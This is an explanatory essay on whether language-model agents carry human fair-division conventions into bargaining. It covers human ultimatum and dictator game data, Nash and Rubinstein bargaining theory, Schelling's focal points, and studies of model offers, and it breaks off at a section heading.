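# Do language models carry human fair-division conventions into bargaining with each other?

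## How do people divide a surplus, and what does theory say they should do?

Suppose two language-model agents, each working for a different person, have to divide 100 dollars. If they agree on a division, each person receives the agreed share. Otherwise, neither person receives anything. Two people in this position often settle on 50 dollars each, and they often refuse an offer of much less, even though refusing costs them money. Do language-model agents do the same with each other, and if so, why? An agent that proposes half may have picked up a human habit from its training text, calculated that half is the best it can get, or been trained by its developer to be generous to whoever it deals with. All three explanations fit an even split of 100 dollars, so distinguishing them requires games in which they lead to different splits.

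In economics, the surplus is the total gain that an agreement creates over what the parties would have without it. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. In the example both outside options are zero, so the surplus is the whole 100 dollars. Suppose instead that one of the two people would get 20 dollars anyway if the talks failed. The surplus is then 80 dollars, and an equal split could mean two things. Splitting the whole sum equally gives each person 50 dollars, while splitting the surplus equally gives 60 dollars (20 plus 40) to the person with the 20-dollar outside option and 40 to the other. The same arithmetic applies to a sale. If a buyer will pay at most 120 dollars for a bicycle and the seller will accept no less than 80, those limits are their reservation prices and the surplus is 40 dollars. The price they agree on determines each side's surplus share,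 which is the fraction of the 40 dollars it gets.

### Three games and their standard predictions

Most experiments on division use one of three small games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The standard prediction comes from backward induction, which means reasoning backward from a game's last move. A responder who cares only about money prefers one dollar to none and so accepts any positive offer. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount possible. If the sum is 100 dollars and offers must be in whole dollars, the proposer keeps 99.

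Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. The last condition excludes some Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. As Schank and Miller (2026) note in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, an even division is also a Nash equilibrium if the responder will reject anything below half. Backward induction rules it out because such a responder, if actually offered 40 dollars, would do better to take the money.

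The dictator game removes the recipient's veto, so one player divides the sum and the other must accept the division. A divider who cares only about money gives nothing, and doesn't need to predict how the recipient will respond.

In the Nash demand game, two players divide a sum, say 100 dollars, by naming their demands at the same time, and they receive them only if the demands fit within the sum. Theory predicts very little here, because every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 dollars is an equilibrium. If one player is going to demand 70 dollars, the other's best reply is 30, and if one is going to demand 50, the best reply is 50. A split of 99 and 1 is therefore as stable as an even split. Self-interest gives each player a reason to demand whatever they expect the other to leave, but it doesn't determine what they expect.

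### What people do

Proposers in the ultimatum game offer more, and responders reject more often, than backward induction predicts. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first experiment in 1982 with sums of 4 to 10 German marks, and proposers offered 36.7% of the sum on average. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4%, with responders rejecting 16.2% of offers. Schank and Miller, drawing on several such meta-analyses, put the mean offer at 41.5% and the rejection rate at 16%. The most common single offer is half. Fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth of the sum or less, although backward induction predicts that all offers would fall in roughly that range.

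Schank and Miller also report that the lowest share responders will accept averages 27.1%, so proposers offer about 14 percentage points more than the average responder requires. Some of this margin may be prudence rather than generosity, because a proposer doesn't know which responder is on the other side. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) report in *In Search of Homo Economicus* that responders in industrial societies reject offers below 20% of the sum with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. At those odds, a proposer who tries to keep 80 of 100 dollars can expect between 32 and 48 dollars, while one who offers half gets 50 dollars almost for certain. A proposer who cares only about money and knows how people respond may well offer half.

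The dictator game separates the two motives because the recipient cannot reject the offer. Dictators give less, about 28% of the sum on average in Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that a later recheck by Zhang and Ortmann found the study robust with one exception, which concerns games in which the dictator can also take money from the recipient. Among university students the most common gift is nothing, with a second cluster at half, so the 28% average describes few actual dictators.

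Subtracting one average from the other gives only a crude estimate of how much of the ultimatum offer comes from fairness (28 points) and how much from fear of rejection (12 points), because the averages come from different sets of studies and the gap between the games varies. *Social preferences across different populations* (2021) combined 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results in one database and found that the gap tends to be much smaller in less economically developed countries.

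The split people consider proper is closer to equal than the split they actually make. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, treat the equal split as the social norm in the dictator game. In their account, a dictator who gives less feels discomfort that grows with the distance from the norm, and some people feel it more strongly than others. The norm is also conditional, since dictators who worked for the money may feel that the recipient deserves less of it.

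Ultimatum game results depend on the experimental procedure, which matters when comparing people with language models. A meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the share offered was less than 6 percentage points lower at the largest stakes than at the smallest, though responders rejected less often when more money was at stake. First-time players offered nearly 3 points more than experienced ones. The rejection rate was about 13 points higher when responders set a minimum acceptable offer in advance instead of reacting to a real one. The meta-analysis also excluded studies that used hypothetical money, so its figures describe people who stood to lose real money by rejecting an offer, whereas a language model usually loses only points in a prompt.

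### How far the figures vary

Nearly all of those experiments used students. Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes worth a day or two's wages. Mean offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The most common offer, which is consistently half in industrial societies, varied from 15% to 50% in these societies.

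Responders differed even more. The Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were at or below 30% of the sum. Hadza foragers in Tanzania rejected 24% of all offers, and 43% of those at or below 20% of the sum. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues connect this to gift-giving in New Guinea, where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in a subordinate position and creates a debt that the giver may call in at any time. They suggest that players related the unfamiliar game to a familiar situation and did what was proper in that situation. Two features of daily life, how much a group gains from working together and how much its members rely on markets, accounted for 68% of the variation in mean offers between groups. Age, sex and relative wealth explained none of it.

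Bargaining behavior varies less among larger societies. Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped their results by region and found significant differences in what responders refuse, but not in what proposers offer. They also point out a weakness in earlier comparisons between countries. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan and another found the reverse, but each sampled only one city per country, so the differences could have been local rather than national.

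The variation matters because it suggests that half is, at least in part, a convention: a regular way of settling a recurring problem that people follow because they expect others to follow it, though another way could have served. Driving on the right is the usual example. A proposer among the Machiguenga who offers 15% and sees it accepted is following local expectations just as a student in Pittsburgh does by offering 50%. (How such a convention can arise in a population through repeated play is a separate question.)

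### Focal points

Conventions need repetition, but people can also settle on the same division the first time they meet a problem, without speaking. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling explained that they can do this by using a focal point, an option that stands out, so that people who cannot communicate expect each other to choose it (Schelling, 1980). A focal point need not be the best or fairest option, but it helps if it is unique. For example, if a map shows one house and many crossroads, people who want to meet do well to go to the house.

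Schelling tried a set of such problems on acquaintances. One was the Nash demand game with $100. Of the 40 people who answered, 36 claimed exactly $50, one claimed $49, and another $49.99. The sample was informal and nobody was paid, but the agreement is striking for a game in which theory allows any division.

In another of Schelling's problems, the focal point depends on which facts people are given. Two people with yearly incomes of 100 and 150 dollars must together pay 25 dollars in tax. Each writes down a contribution without consulting the other. If the contributions total less than 25 dollars, each must pay the full 25. Schelling observes that the logic is the same as in the first problem, since one can imagine that both pay 25 dollars and then divide a refund of 25. Yet most people divided the tax in proportion to income, 15 dollars and 10, instead of evenly. Five of the six with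 the high income and seven of the ten with the low income did so. Merely mentioning the incomes had made them seem relevant. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, the proportional answer stood out less and most people went back to an even split.

In a third problem, a man who has lost 16 dollars and the person who found it must submit compatible claims or lose the money. A mediator suggests to each that the owner take 11 dollars and the finder 5. All fifteen people who answered, owners and finders alike, wrote down the mediator's figures.

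Schelling argued that an even split is arbitrary too, and owes its pull to "a kind of recognizable mathematical purity". It seems fair only when nobody knows anything that might count against it, such as who needs the money or where it came from. This is a risk for experiments on language models, because a prompt that mentions only a round sum and two players with no history leaves out most of the reasons for choosing a split other than 50-50.

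### Two ways of calculating a half

Bargaining theory tries to derive agreement from what people want, whereas focal points explain it by what people notice. *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, a survey by the economist Alvin Roth, traces the long-held view that pure bargaining has no determinate outcome to Edgeworth in 1881. Two later theories, which start from quite different assumptions, each derive a determinate outcome. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, describes them as two different justifications for a 50-50 split of the surplus.

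John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not model the talking at all. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and showed that only one settlement meets them all. It should waste nothing. If the two parties' positions are identical, it should treat them identically (this is the symmetry condition). It should not depend on the units in which either party's satisfaction is measured. And striking out options that nobody would have chosen should not change it. The one settlement that satisfies these conditions maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options:

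(x1 − o1) × (x2 − o2)

Here x1 and x2 are what the parties receive and o1 and o2 are their outside options. If both care only about the expected amount of money and both outside options are zero, dividing 100 dollars means maximising x(100 − x), where x is the first party's share. A 90-10 division gives a product of 900, a 60-40 division gives 2,400 and an even division gives the maximum, 2,500. Symmetry implies the same result, because a settlement that treats identical parties alike and wastes nothing must give each half. If the first party has an outside option of 20 dollars, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. The first party then receives its 20 dollars plus half of the remaining 80, because Nash's solution equally divides the surplus rather than the whole sum.

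Ariel Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modeled the bargaining process itself. Two players take turns proposing a division, with no limit on the number of rounds. To each player, a dollar received one round later is worth d dollars now, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A patient player has a d close to 1. The discount factor is d1 for the player who proposes first and d2 for the other.

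Let v1 be the share that the first player can secure when it is that player's turn to propose, and v2 the share that the second player can secure in the same position. The second player will accept an offer only if it is worth at least as much as waiting one round and proposing, which is d2 × v2. The first player offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so v1 = 1 − d2 × v2. By the same reasoning v2 = 1 − d1 × v1. Putting the second equation into the first gives the first mover's share:

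v1 = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

With d1 = d2 = 0.9, the first player's share is 0.1 divided by 0.19, or about 52.6% of the sum. The second player receives 47.4%, and the two agree in the first round because both can foresee what they would lose by delaying. For equally patient players, the shares simplify to 1/(1 + d) and d/(1 + d), and both approach one half as d approaches 1, as Crawford (2013) sets out in the lecture course *Behavioural Economics*. Unequal patience changes the shares considerably. If d1 stays at 0.9 and d2 falls to 0.8, the first player gets about 71%. If d2 is zero, meaning the second player places no value on later payoffs, the first player takes everything and the game reduces to the ultimatum game.

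Two agents that calculate perfectly and know no human customs would still split the surplus evenly, or nearly so, in a symmetric negotiation between patient players. An even split between language models in that setting is therefore not evidence that they borrowed a human convention. Better evidence comes from games where calculation leads to an uneven split, either because one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a responder who will accept anything, or because the players have unequal outside options or unequal patience.

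### Equal chances or equal money

Roth and several colleagues ran experiments in which Nash's theory and a sense of fairness could lead to different divisions. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports one of these experiments and reviews the earlier ones. The two players bargained over lottery tickets instead of cash. Each ticket gave its holder a one per cent chance of winning a personal prize, and the two prizes could differ in size. If the players failed to agree, neither won anything.

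The tickets let an experimenter work out how players value risky outcomes, which Nash's theory requires and which normally cannot be observed. Because the lottery has only two results, the experimenter can set the value of winning at 1 and of losing at 0. A player with 40% of the tickets then has a valuation of exactly 0.4, whatever the prize. Changing a prize changes only the units, which do not matter in Nash's theory, so the theory always predicts that each player gets half the tickets, no matter how large the prizes are or who knows about them.

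Suppose one player's prize is 20 dollars and the other's is 5. If each gets half of the tickets, they have equal chances of winning, but the first player's expected winnings are 10 dollars and the second's are only 2.50. If the first player gets 20 tickets and the second gets 80, each has expected winnings of 4 dollars. Either division could reasonably be called equal. When neither player knew the other's prize, agreements clustered tightly around half of the tickets each. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize wanted more than half of the tickets and often got it.

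*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) then varied which player knew both prizes, 20 and 5 dollars, and whether this was common knowledge, meaning that each player knew what the other knew, knew that the other knew it, and so on. The 5-dollar player's knowledge made the larger difference. Agreements stayed near half of the tickets when that player knew only their own prize, but a second cluster appeared near the 20-80 division when they knew both. Common knowledge mainly affected whether the players agreed at all, with more failures when it was absent. This makes sense if each player held out for the kind of equality that suited them, because a player who demands equal money can easily look greedy to someone who may not know that the prizes differ.

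These results all fit Schelling's tax problem, where merely stating people's incomes changed the answer, and not a theory in which only the valuations matter. The experiments also show that a preference for equality does not determine a division by itself, because bargainers still have to decide which quantity to equalise. Information that leaves the strategic structure unchanged can change that decision.

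### Language models as bargainers

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human writing, with small adjustments to its internal numbers after each error. That writing includes people haggling and sharing bills, as well as textbooks that derive the 99-1 prediction, so pretraining could plausibly teach either answer. In post-training, the developer trains the model further with examples of good answers, human or automated feedback, or rewards for success at tasks, which shapes how it behaves towards users. Anyone with access to the finished model can then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task or disposition. A model acts as an agent when a surrounding program puts the situation into its input, carries out its output as a move and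 feeds back what happened. This setup can be very simple in a bargaining experiment. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) described an ultimatum game to their models in a few sentences and required a reply in a fixed format, with a reason, an amount to keep and an amount to hand over.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it bargains for. Many experiments don't specify one, so it is unclear whose money the agent is supposed to care about. Experiments also differ in whether copies of one model bargain with each other (self-play) or different models do (cross-play). Easy agreement in self-play is weak evidence of a shared human convention, because two copies have had identical training and may expect the same division from each other, whatever that division is.

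## Do models offer half when one of them proposes the division?

An offer of half in the ultimatum game is hard to explain as strategic calculation if the responder will accept almost anything. Araujo and Uhlig tried the game on six models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a 32B version of DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral 7B. (The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and is a rough measure of its size.) All except GPT-5 mini were small enough to run on a laptop, and none was among the strongest models of its time.

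The sum to divide was 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. In two versions of the prompt, the model decided for itself how much to offer a person or another AI model. In the other two, a user had the money and asked the model how much to propose to a person or to an AI. This makes 16 combinations for each model. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 repetitions of each combination, then reduced this to 50 after seeing that the answers varied little. Every repetition started from a blank context. The AI opponent was only mentioned in the prompt, so no two models played against each other. In separate prompts, each model was asked for the lowest share it would accept as responder.

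### Three patterns of offer

GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook prediction, giving away 7.5% of the sum on average. The smaller Llama gave away the most, at 67.9%.

| Model | Average offer, all settings | Offer to another AI, $10 | Offer to another AI, $10,000 | Lowest share it would accept, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 9% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 50% | 5% | 11.8% |
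| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 54% | 6% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 92% | about 100% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 57% | 48% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 68% | 32% | 36.3% |

The two middle columns cover the case most relevant here, in which the model decides for itself and believes it faces another AI. Their values are approximate because they come from straight lines that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to the offers. At high stakes, the line for the larger Llama exceeds 100%, although no real offer can. We can safely take this to mean that the model gives away practically everything.

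Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three modes. In Spock mode, named after the logical *Star Trek* character, a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In human mode, it offers a nearly equal split and rejects low offers. In altruistic mode, it gives away well over half. The same model can move between all three modes when the stakes or the players change, so the modes describe individual answers better than they describe models.

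Gemma and DeepSeek both offer about half when they have 10 dollars to share with another AI. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowers the offer by 15 or 16 percentage points, so at 10,000 dollars they offer about a twentieth. Under standard theory, the percentage should not depend on the size of the sum. People also offer a smaller share as the stakes grow, but the decline is far less steep. The two models' pattern is hard to describe as a convention of equal division. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly change with the stakes.

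The larger Llama offers another AI more than 90% of the sum at every stake when it decides for itself, but it recommends offering 7% or less when a user asks for advice about the same game against the same kind of opponent. Gemma advises a user who faces an AI to offer almost nothing out of 10 dollars but more than 80% out of 10,000, whereas its own offers fall as the stakes rise.

When models explained offers of more than half, they often described rejection as the main danger and a generous offer as insurance against it. Mistral, advising a user with 10 dollars, suggested keeping 1 dollar and giving 9 to the AI. Some explanations misused game theory terms, for example by calling the game zero-sum (one player's gain is always the other's loss), although a rejection costs both players. Araujo and Uhlig warn that these explanations do not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. They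 suspect that the generosity comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards answers people rate as helpful and polite, but they did not compare any model with a version that lacked this training.

### What models accept

People offer close to half partly because other people reject much lower offers. Four of the six models would accept much less than people, whose minimum averages about 27% of the sum. GPT-5 mini would accept 0.2%, and the larger Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek have average minimums between 10% and 17%. The smaller Llama normally requires at least half, but when it decides for itself and the proposer is another AI, its minimum is about 23% at 10 dollars and falls towards zero as the sum grows.

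Only Mistral's demands are similar to its offers. It offers another AI roughly half, and its average demand as responder is 47%. Its answers also vary more than those of the other models, so it follows the human custom loosely at best.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that compare models with people, and also concluded that in bargaining games models make more equal offers and reject fewer unfair ones than people do. Teo worked largely from abstracts and could rarely extract the size of the difference. Most of the bargaining studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

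A much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also gives way, though in a different sort of negotiation. In a test from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), it divides packages of food, water and firewood with the leader of another group. The other leader threatens to walk away, which would leave each group with 5 points, or 10 in total. Astra has just shown that the best split is worth 42 points in total, yet it accepts the other leader's split, worth 40, in all three runs, and again in all three at a higher reasoning effort. It takes 40 points over 10 and doesn't punish the threat, as backward induction predicts. Because the two groups share one score, the test doesn't show who Astra thinks should get more.

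If responders behave like this, the human reason for offering half largely disappears, because a model that made a lower offer to another model would probably not be rejected. A proposer trained mostly on text about human responders could still make the offer that would work best with a person, even when the responder is a model.

### How much money proposers give up

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money proposers gave up by making these offers. If a responder will accept no less than 25 dollars out of 100, the proposer can keep at most 75. A proposer who offers 50 gives up a third of that 75, and one who offers 20 gives up all of it because the responder rejects the offer. For human responders, Araujo and Uhlig assumed a minimum acceptable offer of 25%. For AI responders, they used the average minimum that the same model had stated in the same situation, so the estimate in effect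 pairs each model with a copy of itself.

When a model decided for itself and faced another AI, the larger Llama gave up 96% of what it could have kept, Gemma 65%, the smaller Llama 47%, DeepSeek 28%, Mistral 11% and GPT-5 mini 8%. Most models gave up more when they faced a person. Araujo and Uhlig take this as a further sign that training has made the models too accommodating.

That explanation fits the Llamas' losses but not all of the others, because an offer that is too low costs the proposer even more than one that is too high. GPT-5 mini forgoes about 60% when it faces a person. It offers people 17% to 19% on average, mostly below the assumed minimum of 25%, so its loss comes from offering too little. DeepSeek forgoes 100% when it advises a user who faces an AI. It recommends offering 10%, but when responding to a human proposer, it would itself demand more than that at every stake.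 The estimate therefore supports the conclusion that these models do not choose offers by working out what the responder will accept, but not that they are generous.

### Anthropic's models and a wider test

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers far more models, 25 from seven developers, across 38 games. In the ultimatum game, where the proposer divides 100 tokens, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%. These offers were at or slightly above the human average and well above GPT-5 mini's in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. OpenAI's newest models offered less than Anthropic's. Affonso also included the dictator game but reports no separate figure for it.

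The models' written reasoning differs in the same direction. Across all 38 games, Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words and GPT-5 Nano used it 0.2 times. GPT-5 Nano used "equilibrium" three times as often as Opus. Affonso attributes such differences mainly to each developer's training, though they can also change considerably between generations of the same developer's models.

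Only some of these results come from bargaining between models. Affonso ran two separate experiments. In one, 16 mostly cheap models played every game against each other and against copies of themselves, with five trials for each pairing. In the other, nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, which are programmed rules, with one trial for each combination. Affonso limited the second experiment in this way because frontier models cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial. Of the six Anthropic models, only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 made offers to other language models, while the four larger ones made offers only to fixed strategies, in a handful of games each.

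The ultimatum game apparently lasted ten rounds with the full history visible, since most of the games did and Affonso does not list it as an exception. Repeated rounds give a proposer a selfish reason to be fair early on, because a responder who rejects a low offer in round one may get a better one in round two. This also makes an offer of 45% weaker evidence of a fairness convention than it would be in a one-shot game.

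### Giving half when nobody can refuse

In the dictator game, where the recipient has no veto, people give about 28% on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on this game, including DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the models typically gave exactly half.

They mainly wanted to know whether this result would hold when the prompt changed. They wrote ten neutral wordings of the task and ran each ten times. They then varied one thing at a time: the amount, the unit (currencies, but also liters of water and kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference for most models. The long system prompts that companies write for their own products sometimes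 made a large difference. DeepSeek's made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, and so did the one for xAI's Grok. Claude's had no significant effect on any model. The paper is not quite consistent about Llama, listing it both among the models that these prompts affected and among those that held steady.

When models left the equal split, they mostly gave away more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Gemini became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous. It also gave away much more when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin". Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the other models did. Claude and DeepSeek almost always stayed very close to half.

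Fear of rejection cannot explain any gift in this game. A convention of equal division can explain a gift of half but not one of 80%, which more likely comes from a trained habit of pleasing the other party. So the behavior of Claude and DeepSeek, which consistently give half, looks more like a norm, while that of Gemini and Grok, which give generous but erratic amounts, looks more like accommodation. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model trained to give safe answers might also settle on half.

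Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with records of human play in both games. Each model made 100 valid decisions in each role. As dictators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave more than people did. This is compatible with Einwiller and colleagues' finding that Qwen was relatively selfish, because they compared it with other models rather than with people.

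As proposers in the ultimatum game, the four models differed less from people, and only Qwen offered significantly more. As responders, all except DeepSeek would accept less than people would. GPT-4o was the clearest case, as it would accept 1 dollar out of 100 every time, although it gave away exactly 50 every time it was dictator. No single attitude to money explains both choices, because a purely selfish player would never give away the 50, and a player who cared strongly about equality might well refuse the dollar.

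GPT-4o may be giving the answers people would approve of, and so following what people say one should do more closely than people themselves do. Giving half is the accepted norm for a dictator, though most human dictators give less, and taking a dollar instead of nothing is sensible advice. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

### How often is it exactly half?

An average offer near half is poor evidence that a model offers half. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the larger Llama offered 44% on average, close to the human figure of about 41%. But that average combines offers of nearly everything to other AIs with advice to users that often starts in single digits, and hardly any of the model's typical offers fall near the middle.

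When both sides are models, the fitted offer is within five points of half in only five of the 24 combinations of model and stake. Three of the five come from Mistral, whose answers are scattered, and the other two come from Gemma and DeepSeek when they divide 10 dollars. Among people, half is the most common ultimatum offer, at least in industrial societies.

The dictator game produces far more exact halves than the ultimatum game. GPT-4o chose half 100 times out of 100, and half was the typical answer for most of the eight models that Einwiller and colleagues tested. Humans do the opposite, choosing half more often when the responder can veto the offer. The result is also evidence against the idea that models choose half by working out what a responder will accept, since they choose it most reliably when the responder can't refuse. The comparison is rough because the results for the two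 games come mostly from different experiments with different models.

A hundred identical answers from one model should also not count as a hundred independent choices of an equal split. Wang and colleagues measured how widely decisions varied across all their games, as a fraction of the possible range. The figure was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. Only Llama 3.1 8B, the second smallest of the four models, varied about as much as people do. Unlike sampling many people, which shows the range of answers in a population, repeating a prompt mostly shows how consistently one model gives the same answer.

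Newer models' answers still vary less than people's, even when the task is to reproduce human variety. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to predict what people do in economic games and how they respond to personality surveys. Averaged over nine tasks, the predictions of Claude Opus 5 had 53% of the spread of the human answers, those of GPT-5.6 Sol 63% and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%. These three models predicted the average human answer better than the spread. Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 93% of the human spread. The models were imitating people and not bargaining for themselves, so these figures do not show what they would offer, but they suggest caution about using a model's average to represent a population.

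*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also tested some 2026 models in a game where an exactly equal contribution is easy to recognize. Each member of a group pays into a common fund over ten rounds, and the group must reach a target. A fair share is 2 units per round. With partners who always paid their fair share, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid exactly 2 every round in all 50 games, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 46, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 22. Grok 4.20 paid the exact share in about half its games and twice as much in about half. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the group one payment short of the target. The partners were scripts and nobody proposes a division in this game, but the results show that even models of about the same date can differ widely in how consistently they contribute the exact equal share.

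Wording can change any of these counts. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) reworded seven economic tasks, including the dictator and ultimatum games, without changing any payoffs. A player could be "Employee 47" in one version and "Player A" in another. They fitted a simple description of each model's behavior to some versions and used it to predict behavior in a version they had held back. For the five models they tested, this description often predicted worse than one fitted to the held-back version itself. Behavior carried over best for DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the five.

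The answer format also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced free answers with a list of 21 options, the average decision changed significantly in 55% of their comparisons. It is therefore safest to limit a claim that some model "offers half" to that model with a particular prompt.

### When the opponent is a machine

Most of these experiments do not tell the model what it is playing against. Affonso's prompts mention "another player", and Einwiller and colleagues' example prompt mentions "a participant". A model may reasonably take these words to mean a person, since descriptions of human experiments in its training data use the same words. The exception is Araujo and Uhlig, who varied the opponent and kept the rest of the game the same.

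In their data, DeepSeek's behavior depends most clearly on whether the responder is a person or an AI. When it decides for itself, it offers a person 50% at every stake from 10 to 10,000 dollars. It offers another AI about the same share at the lowest stake, but its offer falls to 6% as the stake rises. When it advises a user, it similarly recommends offering nearly half to a human and 10% to an AI. DeepSeek seems to have a rule of equal division for people, which it applies to AIs only when little money is involved. If the rule were general, the responder's label should not matter.

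GPT-5 mini, the smaller Llama and Mistral also offered people more than they offered AIs, by 7 to 13 percentage points on average. Gemma offered people about 24 points less than it offered AIs. The larger Llama showed no clear difference overall, and its offers depended far more on whether it was deciding for itself or advising someone.

People also offer less to players labeled as AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points, where any two members could close a deal. All the players were human, but the screen labeled some as AI. In their opening proposals, players shown to the others as human offered an average of 3.3 points to an opponent labeled human and 2.4 to one labeled AI. In mixed groups, players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round. Describing the AI as a delegate acting for a human made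 little difference to the gap.

Godazgar and colleagues could not tell whether their players expected an AI to settle for less or thought that it deserved less. The same uncertainty applies to the models. GPT-5 mini's stated reason for a 1% offer was that a rational responder should accept any positive amount, which sounds like a prediction about the opponent. If models generally reason this way, offering a machine less is a sound strategy, because most of the machines tested would accept it. But the offers could look the same if models have instead absorbed a human habit of treating machines as less entitled. A dictator game that varied only whether the recipient was labeled human or machine would help separate the two explanations, because the recipient cannot reject the offer and the dictator therefore has no need to predict the response.

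## Is the equal split remembered or worked out?

A model might offer half of 100 dollars because it follows a human convention, because it was trained to be generous, because it correctly calculated that offer, or because it recognizes the ultimatum game and repeats the results that economists have published about it. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change either the payoffs or the familiar description while keeping the other the same.

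For a sum of 100, the explanations predict roughly the following.

| Explanation | Rejection pays the responder 40 | Same payoffs, but the story isn't about sharing | Recipient cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied convention | Offers stay near 50 | Offers may fall, because nothing calls for sharing | Gifts near 50 |
| Memorised experiment | Offers stay at 40 to 50, and responders refuse less than about 30 | Offers change if the model fails to recognize the game | Gifts near the published average of 28 |
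| Trained generosity | Offers of 50 or more, and responders accept low offers | Offers stay high if there is still someone to please | Gifts of 50 or more |
| Calculation | Offers of about 40, and responders refuse less than 40 | No change | Nothing |

The trained-generosity explanation makes the vaguest predictions, since almost any high offer fits it. The explanations can also combine. A model might recall that half is the usual offer and then work out whether the payoffs make half a bad offer.

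### An example with an outside option

Suppose a proposer divides 100 points, and a responder who rejects the offer gets 40 points while the proposer gets nothing. Agreement then creates a surplus of 60. A responder who cares only about points accepts anything above 40, so a payoff-maximising proposer offers 40, or 41 to avoid a tie, and keeps practically the whole surplus. A proposer who splits the 100 points equally offers 50. Compared with no deal, the responder then gains 10 points and the proposer gains 50, or five sixths of the surplus. A proposer who splits the surplus equally offers 70, the responder's 40 plus half of 60.

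Bargaining theory also gives 70. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares Nash's solution with two other rules for dividing a gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained, and the egalitarian rule makes the smaller gain as large as possible. If both parties care only about expected points, all three rules give each party a gain of 30. The rules can give different splits when one party dislikes risk more than the other. If one agent values its share of a pie at face value and the other values its share at the square root of its size, Nash's rule gives the first agent two thirds of the pie and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it about 62%. An uneven offer can therefore be the correct result of assumptions that the experimenter didn't have in mind.

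An outside option of 40 is a poor test of proposers because people offer about 40% on average, so a model that offers 40 may be calculating or may be remembering the published average. An outside option of 60 would work better because each rule would give a different offer: 60 to maximise the proposer's payoff, 50 to split the whole sum equally, 80 to split the surplus equally, and 40 to match the remembered average. For responders, however, an outside option of 40 works well. People usually refuse only offers below about 30, so a responder that copies them would usually accept an offer between 30 and 40, while one that calculates would refuse it.

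### Twelve small models as responders

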